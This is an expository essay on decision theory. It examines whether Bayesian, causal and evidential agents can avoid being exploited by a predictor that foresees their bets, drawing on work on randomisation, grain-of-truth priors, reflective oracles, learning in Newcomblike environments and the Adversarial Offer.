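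The standard bet can become such a case. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, by the economists Reny and Robson, lets each player assign a probability to the opponent finding out their mixed strategy. Suppose the agent must fix its strategy in advance, gives this event a probability of 0.1, and otherwise expects yes and no to be equally likely. "Always yes" is then worth 0.9 × $0.05 − 0.1 × $1 = −$0.055, while a fair coin is still worth $0.05. Expected utility now calls for a coin, because P(S) is no longer the same for every strategy. But if the agent chooses only after hearing the question, its choice can no longer affect the answer, and causal expected utility again gives it no reason to prefer the coin.

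Icard allows the choice to be evidence about the state. A skilled opponent may have anticipated the agent's inclination, so the agent can learn something about what the opponent has done by noticing that inclination. He says that if randomising is right in such cases, his two rationales must explain why.

One of them is that an agent who has run out of time to think should take the best-looking option it knows, even if that option is to choose at random. Icard's example is a footballer taking a penalty. Choosing a side at random gives the kicker an even chance of wrong-footing the goalkeeper, and there is no time to work out a strategy that would reliably do better, though further thought might lead to a definite choice.

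This covers a person who meets the predictor and cannot form a credence worth trusting, but not Kosoy's agent, which already has a prior and has finished its calculations. Whenever that agent's credence differs from 1/2, the option that looks best to it is a definite bet. More thought would not help it in the way Icard describes. Icard quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that for any randomised method there is a better one without randomness that takes more thinking. This fails against a perfect predictor, because the predictor also foresees the result of the extra thinking.

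Icard's other rationale for randomising is limited memory, which applies even to an agent that can calculate effortlessly. He imagines a driver who will meet 35 stop signs. Running one carries a 10 per cent risk of a fine worth 20 units, and stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K, since wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop 32 times and run three signs, at an expected cost of 27.1, but a driver who cannot remember earlier signs cannot follow it. Such a driver could use a fixed rule, either always stopping, which costs 28.1, or never stopping, which costs 71 on average. Running each sign with probability 0.1 is better than both, with an average cost of 27.4.

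In a second example, an agent must learn whether a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. Each is equally likely at the start, and the agent can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99 until the first tails and 90 from then on. This rule is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses but little better than chance after 500, because by then even the 99 per cent coin has almost certainly landed tails once. If the agent instead has about a 3 per cent chance of switching back to 99 on each later head, it is right at least 77 per cent of the time after the first few dozen tosses. Kuhn's theorem fails here, since no mixture of equally forgetful deterministic rules can match this behaviour.

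Memory matters against opponents who merely learn faster. In Zollman's example, the poker professional Annie Duke found that Erik Seidel adapted to every change in her play before she could adapt to his. She switched to a strategy that minimised her greatest possible loss, and beat him. A player with a better memory might not have needed that strategy. More memory would not help Kosoy's agent, because the predictor can beat any deterministic policy that always bets. Neither of Icard's rationales therefore gives the agent a reason to toss a coin.

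### The dispute over the worst case

Computer scientists often prove that adding randomness improves an algorithm, which seems to conflict with the result about expected utility. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), an online essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses one such proof. The algorithm combines the advice of n experts who each predict yes or no. It starts by giving them equal weight, follows the side with more total weight, and halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A randomised version picks each side with a probability equal to its share of the weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes ten mistakes, the limits are about 34 mistakes for the original version and 19 expected mistakes for the randomised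 one.

Yudkowsky argues that the randomised algorithm's better guarantee comes from an assumption about the environment. The deterministic algorithm reaches its worst-case limit only if the data contradict its prediction whenever slightly more than half the weight is on one side, as if an adversary had chosen them. The proof for the randomised version assumes that the same adversary cannot see the random draws. If it can, the better guarantee no longer holds. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to replace the phrase "worst case" with a description of a superintelligent adversary that can read everything in one's mind except the bits labelled random. He predicted that the deterministic version would do better on most real problems, and it did better in a commenter's simulation of independent experts.

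In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps once the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, for the reason given in the proof above. But a programmer usually doesn't know them. In one of his examples, a quarter of the digits in a long string are ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which half. For a string of a million digits, any deterministic method must inspect 250,001 digits in its worst case. Picking digits at random finds a one after about four tries on average, whatever the string. Other commenters pointed out that a fixed order of inspection would do about as well on a typical string, but Aaronson wanted a method that did not depend on the string being typical.

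The broader question in computer science is whether randomness ever makes a problem solvable in a reasonable time when no deterministic method is fast enough. Most researchers expect that it doesn't. This conjecture, written P = BPP, was still unproven in August 2026, according to *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026). Proving it would not protect Kosoy's agent, because the conjecture concerns running time, not an opponent who knows what the agent will do.

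In 2014 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt returned to the dispute and largely sided with Aaronson. He thought Yudkowsky's description of the adversary made the situation sound too exotic. An opponent only has to be better at rock-paper-scissors for a player to start losing, and randomising will stop the losses. Steinhardt also pointed out that software has to work in many settings. If a component is reliable only when its inputs follow certain probability distributions, every program that uses it has the same restriction.

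Another of his examples has no adversary. A seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. If the buyer pays $450 for a 50 per cent chance of getting the item, each gains $50 on average. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the seller would rather take the $450 and keep the item, and the buyer would rather get the item for certain at that price. The lottery helps because both will accept it.

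Yudkowsky's test with the copied random draws shows that a coin protects only against adversaries who cannot foresee how it lands. His claim that such adversaries are unusual is weaker, because Hagelbarger's matching-pennies machine beat people even though it was far from superintelligent. In any case, Yudkowsky's essay recommends random play against a smarter opponent who knows how one chooses, which is the exception that matters here.

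Steinhardt shows that this exception is common, but he does not show that expected utility recommends the coin. He calls the Bayesian proof ironclad and concludes that one should sometimes set the Bayesian approach aside. A losing player who thinks rock is slightly more likely than scissors or paper will still expect to do best by playing paper. To stop losing without a coin, the player would have to improve their credences faster than the opponent adapts.

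## Why noticing the losses may not help: what the agent can learn

Kosoy's agent loses "indefinitely", so her argument is partly about learning. After fifty straight losses, the agent has strong evidence that something is wrong, but it can use this evidence only if its prior includes a suitable hypothesis and its decision rule lets it act on that hypothesis.

### No plan survives a correct model of the predictor

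If the agent already understands the predictor, it has nothing to learn and is in Bob's position in the two-question game. Bob planned to bet yes, calculated that no was the better bet, and then went back to yes because the predictor would have foreseen the switch.

The four plans that fix a bet on each question are no more stable. Whichever one the agent adopts, it expects to lose $0.475 by keeping to the plan and to gain $0.575 by departing from it. Plans that include abstaining also fail, because one side of the bet is always worth at least $0.05. Under the independence assumption, no deterministic plan is therefore optimal for an agent that correctly foresees how the predictor will respond to the plan.

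Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, reduce the difficulty to a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic and logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical truth, including what its own program will output. If it will choose the first option, it knows that the second would pay 1. If it will choose the second, it knows that the second pays 0. Either way it prefers the option it does not take, so no such agent can follow standard Bayesian decision theory here.

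An agent could avoid the contradiction by not knowing what it will do, but this is difficult for a Bayesian agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a probability distribution gives every logical truth probability 1, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should also know its own action. They add that agents without logical omniscience may have the same problem.

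A deterministic agent that always has an optimal bet must therefore be wrong about the predictor, be wrong about itself, or give up the independence assumption. The agent that used Laplace's rule was wrong about the predictor, which its prior left out.

### Three losses

Now let the agent learn from its results. Suppose it gives a prior probability of 1 per cent to the hypothesis that the game is rigged, so that whichever side it takes loses. It gives the other 99 per cent to the hypothesis that each bet is a fair toss. If its credence that the game is rigged is h, it expects to win with probability (1 − h)/2, and a bet is worth

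2.1 × (1 − h)/2 − 1 = 0.05 − 1.05h

This is negative when h is above 1/21 (about 4.8 per cent), which is equivalent to the odds, h/(1 − h), being above 0.05. The odds start at 1/99 and double with each loss, because a loss is certain if the game is rigged and has probability 1/2 if it is fair.

| Losses so far | Odds that the game is rigged | Credence that it is rigged | Value of the next bet |
|---|---|---|---|
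| 0 | 0.010 | 1.0% | +$0.040 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 2.0% | +$0.029 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 3.9% | +$0.009 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 7.5% | −$0.029 |

The agent loses $3 and abstains from the fourth round on. It still thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that the bets are fair, but it stops because a fair bet is worth only five cents and a rigged one costs a dollar. A much smaller prior probability that the game is rigged delays the decision only a little, to 16 losses for a prior of one in a million and 26 for one in a billion.

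Stopping may be a mistake. Even if the bets were fair, the agent would lose the first three with probability 1/8. It would then leave a favourable game for good, because it could no longer discover that its bets would win.

Another problem is that a single win refutes the rigged hypothesis, and in the two-question game the agent wins a quarter of its bets anyway. A predictor that could win every round might deliberately lose the first, paying $1.10 to make the agent certain that the bets are fair, and then take a dollar from it in each later round. The predictor can plan this because it knows both what the agent will bet next and how it will respond to wins and losses. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that uses the same kind of knowledge. It simulates the agent and rewards it for acting exactly as it would have acted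 if all its past rewards had been zero. An agent that spots this pattern and starts to ignore its rewards, but only while they fit the pattern, is still responding to them.

A sturdier agent would estimate how often its bets win from its own record. Suppose it applies Laplace's rule to that record. After w wins and l losses, its credence that the next bet will win, whichever side it takes, is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). Betting is worthwhile if this is above 1/2.1, a condition that simplifies to

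1.1w − l > −0.1

The left side is the agent's net winnings in dollars, which change in steps of ten cents. The agent therefore bets as long as it is not behind and stops as soon as it falls behind. No predictor, however clever, can take more than $1 from this agent, even though the agent is deterministic and has no model of the predictor.

This agent is again too cautious, because it has a more than 90 per cent chance of eventually abandoning a fair game. It would be more patient if it started as though it had already seen 99 wins and 99 losses. It would then keep betting until it was $10 behind, could lose at most $10.90, and would abandon a fair game about 40 per cent of the time. So "indefinitely" is wrong for at least some agents that update their credences in a Bayesian way.

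### Must a Bayesian assume independence?

Both of these agents hold a belief that the independence assumption excludes, since no single credence p makes both sides of the bet look bad. An agent that uses the same credence whichever way it bets has to give zero probability to the hypothesis that the bet is rigged, and no number of losses will raise that probability.

Neither the probability axioms nor conditionalization requires the agent to treat the answer to a question as independent of its bet. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb introduces independence as a normal assumption about causality, and as a claim about causes it is hard to dispute. If the question is whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, no bet will change the answer. But the agent can accept this and still believe that it is being asked about Canberra because the predictor expected it to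 bet no. That belief is enough for the agent to treat its bet and the answer as correlated.

The usual framework in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, does not include the assumption. An environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far and the action just taken. "Every bet loses a dollar, and abstaining earns nothing" is one of the simplest environments to write down, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses would give it a probability well above one in a billion.

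The causal formula ignores this correlation, so an agent that uses it can describe its situation accurately after fifty losses and still place the fifty-first bet. Using evidential expected utility avoids this problem, and so does attributing each reward to the action that came before it, as is done in reinforcement learning. Kosoy's claim that a Bayesian cannot justify refusing therefore holds only if a Bayesian must use the causal formula.

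### A predictor too large for the prior

Kosoy traces the problem to the agent's prior. On AXRP, she argues that an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. The agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole. A perfect self-model would also lead to a paradox like those of self-reference in logic, because an agent that received a prediction of its own action could do the opposite. A predictor that contains a full model of the agent must therefore be too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe.

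If so, the agent's prior lacks a grain of truth, because it gives the true environment zero probability. Statisticians call such a prior misspecified. Kosoy describes the problem as dogmatism. All the agent's hypotheses have low computational complexity, so the agent is certain that the world has low complexity too. That belief is false, but the agent cannot correct it, because evidence cannot change a credence of 1.

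A grain of truth matters because of a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If the prior gives the true environment any positive probability, the agent's predictions of what it will observe converge to the true probabilities. Gelb adds that the theorem covers only the policy the agent actually follows, so its beliefs about what would happen under another policy can stay wrong for ever. For example, the agent that walked away from a fair game after three losses may never learn that the game was fair.

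An agent with a misspecified prior lacks this guarantee, but it need not lose money. In another of Gelb's examples, a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The estimates from Laplace's rule never converge on this sequence. At the end of each long run, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next run. Yet an agent that uses the rule to bet on the likelier side does well, because it is wrong for only about the first third of each run. After 63 rounds of the standard bet, it has won 39 times and is $18.90 ahead. On the alternating sequence, where the same prior gives a reasonable estimate of the proportions, the agent loses every time. How much the agent loses depends on whether its errors coincide with its bets, and a predictor can make them coincide.

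A commenter on Gelb's essay questioned whether a learner needs hypotheses that it can simulate exactly. Suppose someone labels graphs (sets of points, some of them joined by lines) with whole numbers. The learner knows that the label is the size of either the largest group of points that are all joined to one another or the largest group with no lines between them. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large graphs. But the learner can ask for the label of a graph in which every point is joined to every other. If the graph has n points, the label is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so one question shows which hypothesis is right. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the whole collection of hypotheses and not on how hard each one is to compute.

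Kosoy accepted the example but thought it made little practical difference. She replied that, outside contrived cases, a learner can rarely learn a class of hypotheses that it cannot feasibly evaluate. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a feasibly learnable class that contained an exact description of the real universe. Her reply is convincing about exact descriptions, but the agent in the betting game does not need one. The hypothesis "whichever side I take loses" is enough to stop the losses, even though it leaves out how the predictor works and which questions it will ask.

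A strict Bayesian still faces a difficulty, because each of its hypotheses must give probabilities for everything it observes, including the wording of the questions. A hypothesis that every bet loses must therefore include a model of the questions, and a rival that treats the bets as fair might gain credence for a long time by predicting the questions better. This problem can be overcome in at least one idealised setting. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction whose prior covers all computable hypotheses and favours those with short programs. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalised version of it eventually detects any computable regularity in part of a sequence, even if the rest has no pattern. Kosoy's preferred remedy is to let each hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, which can specify the results of the bets without giving probabilities for the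 questions.

### Players who model one another

Game theorists have long studied a version of this problem in which each player predicts the other. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict one another, and eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, if each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others' strategies. This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy is a best reply to its own beliefs. The class of strategies the players consider must therefore also contain the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. Finding a large class of this kind is called the grain of truth problem.

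*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small class of strategies that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who believes that the other is using one of these strategies has a best reply that is also in the class, which is to defect just before the other is likely to.

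Larger classes run into trouble in games such as matching pennies. If both players followed definite rules and each had learned the other's, each could win every round, which is impossible. John Nachbar turned this difficulty into an impossibility theorem, which he published in 1997 and extended in 2005. For a wide range of games, no class of strategies meets all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
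- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised one gives an appreciable probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the class.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related obstacle. When payoffs include small random amounts, two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players do not randomise. They must then either fail to learn each other's rules or fail to exploit what they have learned.

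Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein presented a solution in 2016. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about the behaviour of programs, including themselves. Each query specifies a program, an output and a probability p. The oracle answers yes if the program will produce that output with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

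Letting the oracle answer at random removes the paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to bet yes, then makes the bet the oracle called less likely. If the oracle always gave the same answer, yes or no, it would be wrong. But if it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program bets yes exactly half the time. That is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random, so its behaviour is consistent.

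The class of strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle contains every computable strategy, and also best replies to uncertainty about which strategy in the class the others are using. No ordinary program can replace the oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the oracle's behaviour, though it cannot determine how close each one is.

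According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It focused on games whose rules the players do not know, and its solution for those games required players that explore more than a Bayesian would. The 2025 paper gives the missing proof for Bayesian players in known repeated games. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time.

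The standard bet has the structure of matching pennies, so an agent and a predictor would approach the same equilibrium if they shared an oracle and met the theorem's other conditions. The agent would gain about $0.05 a round. The result refutes the general claim that an agent cannot have a grain of truth about an opponent that models it in return. But it does not help the deterministic agent, because the oracle's random answers act as a coin. The class of strategies lacks deterministic counterparts to its randomised strategies, which Nachbar's conditions require. The result also requires the players to choose without seeing each other's moves, whereas Kosoy's predictor foresees the bet and would foresee the oracle's random answers too.

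Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the crucial assumption that all players use the same oracle. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Kosoy has a similar doubt, because there are many reflective oracles and players who share one have in effect agreed in advance on an equilibrium for every possible game.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) applies the oracle to Solomonoff induction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent inside it, and the prior has a grain of truth about universes that contain other such agents. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence. When it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact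 copy, it cooperates because it expects the copy to do whatever it does. By the same reasoning, it could learn that its bets and the predictor's answers never match, and decline to bet.

### What learning algorithms do

Simpler learners do not try to model the predictor. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action earns. They usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try others. In the paper's environments, the reward can depend on the learner's policy as well as its action, as it does when someone has predicted the policy.

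They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every action the policy takes must be the best available while the policy stays fixed. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor reads the learner's policy, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, although taking one box would earn more. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects a traveller to choose, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time.

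Whether a value-based learner would learn to decline the standard bet depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor foresees every bet, including the experiments, each bet loses a dollar and abstaining loses nothing. The learner finds this out after trying each side, and then bets only when it experiments.

If the predictor knows the policy but not when the learner will experiment, the learner cannot settle on declining to bet. Under any fixed policy, the answer to the question it hears is yes with some probability p. One of the two bets therefore earns at least $0.05 on average, by the same proof used to show that the Bayesian agent keeps betting, so abstaining is not ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to bet yes half the time and no half the time.

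Even so, the learner may abstain nearly all the time. Suppose the predictor asks both kinds of question equally often when the learner is sure to abstain, but as one bet becomes more likely, it more often asks the kind of question on which that bet loses. While the learner abstains, its rare experiments earn $0.05 on average. Eventually it estimates that betting is profitable, so it starts to bet, loses, and goes back to abstaining. Bell and colleagues derive conditions on how often such learners can take each action in the long run, provided that their experiments become rarer but never stop. In this game, those conditions imply that if the frequencies settle, the share of rounds in which the learner abstains approaches 100 per cent.

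The frequencies need not settle. In one example, the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the learner, and a loss lowers the learner's payoff ten times as much as a win raises it. In simulations, the learner kept moving from one favourite choice to another, and each phase lasted longer than the one before.

Oesterheld and colleagues obtain a firmer guarantee with a different kind of learner. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. In the long run, the learner must not expect more than it earns. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner expects, the learner must keep testing it and may reject it only for failing to deliver the promised reward. One way to build such a learner is to hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, the winner chooses the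 learner's option, and a hypothesis that has promised too much runs out of money.

This learner does learn to decline. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the learner can easily identify an option that always guarantees a certain reward, its average reward will in the limit be at least that high. In the standard bet, abstaining guarantees $0. Against a predictor that wins every round, the learner can average $0 only if the share of rounds in which it bets falls to zero.

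The losses never stop entirely. "Bet yes and expect to gain 50 cents" always has a higher estimated payoff than abstaining, so the learner has to keep testing it, losing a dollar each time. But the tests become so rare that the average loss per round tends to zero. The Bayesian agent with the rigged hypothesis stopped after losing $3, but only because its prior happened to contain a hypothesis that fitted. This learner also doesn't show that Kosoy's Bayesian can escape, because the learner's design doesn't assume logical omniscience or aim to maximise expected utility.

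More recent experiments show that an agent can lose heavily before it learns, even when its prior has a grain of truth. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested Bayesian agents on a choice between two slot machines. In a "risky" world, the machine that pays out more often also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 units. When 99 per cent of the worlds were risky, 4 per cent of runs ended in such a loss if the agent's prior matched this, and 65 per cent did if the prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1 per cent. A 1 per cent prior was enough in the standard bet, where the agent could afford to lose a dollar three times before it changed its mind.

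## Treating one's own choice as evidence: the Adversarial Offer

In the two-question game, Bob values every bet at $0.05 or more and loses an average of $0.475 a round. His arithmetic is correct, but he leaves out the evidence his own bet would give him about which question the predictor has selected. If he includes that evidence, he can refuse to bet without changing any of his beliefs.

### The same beliefs, a different decision

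Suppose Bob understands how the predictor selects its questions. He has just heard one, and he thinks he is as likely to bet yes as no. Whichever way he bets, he expects to lose three times in four. His credences in the four possible combinations are therefore:

| | The answer is yes | The answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Bob bets yes | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Bob bets no | 3/8 | 1/8 |

These credences obey the probability axioms. Bob's unconditional credence in yes is 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2, so by the causal formula either bet is worth $0.05. But conditional on betting yes, his credence in yes is only (1/8) / (1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4, and conditional on betting no, his credence in no is also 1/4. By the evidential formula, either bet is worth 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475. Abstaining is worth $0, so he abstains.

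Bob is a counterexample to Kosoy's claim that nothing in the Bayesian paradigm could justify turning the bets down. He has a prior, updates it by conditionalization, and maximises expected utility as Jeffrey defined it, a definition older than the causal one.

Her argument still has some force, because the evidential formula is not enough by itself. The agent that used Laplace's rule would lose all six rounds with either formula, because its bets and the answers are independent under its prior.

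Bob also needs a view about why he would bet if he did. If he were certain that he would abstain, his credences conditional on betting would be undefined, because calculating them would require dividing by zero. If he thought he could bet only through a slip that the predictor had not foreseen, he would expect the bet to win half the time, and betting would again be worth $0.05. He refuses because he believes the predictor would have foreseen his bet.

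An evidential agent bets against a predictor unless the predictor is accurate enough to profit. That threshold is about 52.4 per cent if the predictor knows the answers and has both kinds of question.

The evidential agent can also strictly prefer to toss a coin. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) shows that in Death in Damascus, the evidential formula favours tossing a coin if the traveller has one that Death cannot foresee. For Bob, tossing a private coin is worth $0.05, more than abstaining and much more than a definite bet. The proof that expected utility never requires a coin toss does not apply here, because it uses the same credences for every option.

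### Two boxes at a dollar each

The Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021, still involves a prediction but no questions. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent, which has no private coin, may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the agent would do and put $3 in each box she expected it not to buy. She and the agent both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

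| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box the agent buys, the $3 is inside only if the seller's prediction was wrong. Buying a box therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 for the agent and $0.25 for the seller, so an evidential agent buys neither.

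A causal agent uses the credences it had before it took its own choice into account. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be its credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. A box contains money unless she predicted that the agent would buy it:

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, because p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. At least one of the two probabilities must therefore be 1/2 or more. By the causal formula, buying the corresponding box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the agent buys a box.

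Suppose, for example, that p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3 and p₀ is 0.1. The agent then expects a net gain of $0.20 from box 1 and $1.10 from box 2, so it buys box 2. Once it has paid, it knows what it chose, and its credence that box 2 is empty rises from 0.3 to 0.75, although the box's contents have not changed. It now agrees with the seller that it paid $1 for something worth $0.75.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a causal agent makes such choices because it mistakenly evaluates its options as if a predictor could foresee everything except the agent's current choice, even when it is sure the predictor is reliable. In their own theory, the agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run, including inside the predictor's model of the agent.

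A less accurate seller can use the same scheme with a smaller prize. Suppose she foresees which box the agent will buy with probability 1/2 + ε, and let x be the prize. The causal agent is sure to buy if x/2 − 1 is positive, so x must be more than $2. The seller expects to gain 1 − (1/2 − ε)x, which is positive if x is below 2/(1 − 2ε). Any prize between these limits works:

2 < x < 2/(1 − 2ε)

The upper limit is about $2.04 for a seller who is right 51 per cent of the time, and $4 for one who is right 75 per cent of the time. If the 51 per cent seller offers $2.02, the agent thinks at least one box is worth a cent or more above its price, and the seller makes about a cent per sale on average.

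The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong described an almost identical game that can go on forever. In each round, the agent says "zero", says "one" or leaves, and Omega predicts which. If Omega correctly predicts the number the agent says, the agent loses 1 unit of utility and plays again. If Omega predicts wrongly, the agent gains 3 and the game ends. Whatever the agent's credences about the prediction, one of the numbers seems to have at least an even chance of winning, so playing is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If Omega never errs, a causal agent never leaves. It can learn from the record that Omega predicts other people perfectly, but it ignores the same fact about itself when it chooses.

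### Paying to avoid one's own choice

In the Adversarial Offer, the agent has one chance in four of winning $2. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the two boxes for $0.20. She has not tried to predict how the agent will respond to this offer, and the agent cannot commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

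An agent that said no on both days would lose nothing. But on Monday, a causal agent treats its choice on Tuesday as an event to forecast. It knows it will buy a box that will probably be empty, so it expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20 instead. The seller is then certain of a profit, even though her predictions are wrong a quarter of the time. She would prefer the agent to refuse to pay on Monday, since she would then expect to make $0.25 on Tuesday.

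The problem comes from how the agent will choose on Tuesday. An agent that used the evidential formula on Monday would also pay if it knew it would use the causal formula the next day.

Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* exploits the change in the agent's valuation in another way. A traveller in Death in Damascus chooses a city and may buy a side bet in the same act. The bet costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if the traveller survives. The causal formula gives survival a probability of 1/2, so the bet has an expected net gain of 0.5 and the traveller buys it. Immediately afterwards, someone offers the traveller 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 on survival. The traveller now expects to die and never have to pay, so accepts. If the traveller survives, the two payments of 3 cancel out, and if the traveller dies, neither is made. The traveller loses 0.5 in both cases.

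Demski concluded that an agent's causal and evidential valuations should agree for any action it might actually take. The argument doesn't apply to actions to which the agent assigns zero credence, and the agent can be exploited less as its credence in the action falls. A commenter objected that adding a bet can change which action is best, so a scheme that works in Death in Damascus might fail elsewhere. Demski replied that the bets could be made very small.

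Jack Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, describes an agent choosing between two rooms. In the first room, the agent receives $35. In the second, it may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes, A and B, which together contain $100. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater put all $100 in B if it expected the agent to take A, and in A if it expected the agent to take B. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

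By the causal formula, the values of A and B always add up to $100, so one of them is worth at least $50 and the agent never takes the envelope. Instead, it opens a box that is almost certainly empty. If the agent knows this about itself, it chooses the first room and takes $35, although it could take $40 from the envelope in the second. Spencer thinks no rational agent would do this, because extra options should not harm someone who chooses well. His Guaranteed Principle requires a rational agent to prefer a decision with an option known to pay a given sum over one in which every option is known to pay less.

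Defenders of causal decision theory can point out that many sensible agents change their preferences over time. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box, and afterwards it takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this change, because the examination ends the agent's influence over the contents of the box. But no comparable event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The seller filled the boxes on Sunday and the agent learns nothing new about them, so only its way of looking at its choice has changed.

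Spencer also denies that a sure loss over several choices always shows irrationality. His example is a variant of a problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent takes either an opaque box alone or the box and $10. The box holds $50 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and a debt of $50 otherwise. Before looking inside, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was right, either staking $75 to win $25 if it was or staking $25 to win $75 if it was not. Taking the box alone and betting against the prediction yields $25 whether or not the prediction was right. Taking the box and the $10 and betting on the prediction loses $15 either way, and a causal agent may well do that.

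Ahmed uses such cases against the main argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, that argument relies on the principle that an agent should not choose an act if some identifiable alternative would certainly have left the agent better off. Ahmed thinks the principle should apply equally to sequences of acts, and agents who follow causal decision theory violate it there.

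Spencer is not persuaded. He compares the agent at the two stages to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose reasonably given their beliefs but get a bad result. This excuse does not apply to the case of the two rooms, because if the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to hold the $100, then by the causal formula it values every plan for the second room above the $35, both before and after it enters.

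### Can anyone make the prediction?

A causal decision theorist might deny that a seller could predict the agent, which would be a complete defence if true. But a prize just above $2 lets the seller exploit even the smallest pattern in the agent's choices, and a seller who can read a deterministic program's code can predict what it will choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be strange to conclude that no deterministic program can follow causal decision theory.

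Radford Neal, a statistician, develops a subtler version of the defence in *When to take one box, when to take two* (August 2026). In Ahmed's problem, an agent that compares whole strategies by the causal formula keeps changing its mind, because leaning towards either choice of boxes makes the other look better. Neal imagines a display that shows "1" or "2", a button that switches between them, and a timer that makes the displayed choice final at a moment the agent cannot judge exactly. The agent keeps pressing the button, and which number is showing when the timer runs out depends on stray thoughts and fidgeting, so the agent is in effect choosing at random. A predictor could foresee the outcome only by simulating the whole person in detail.

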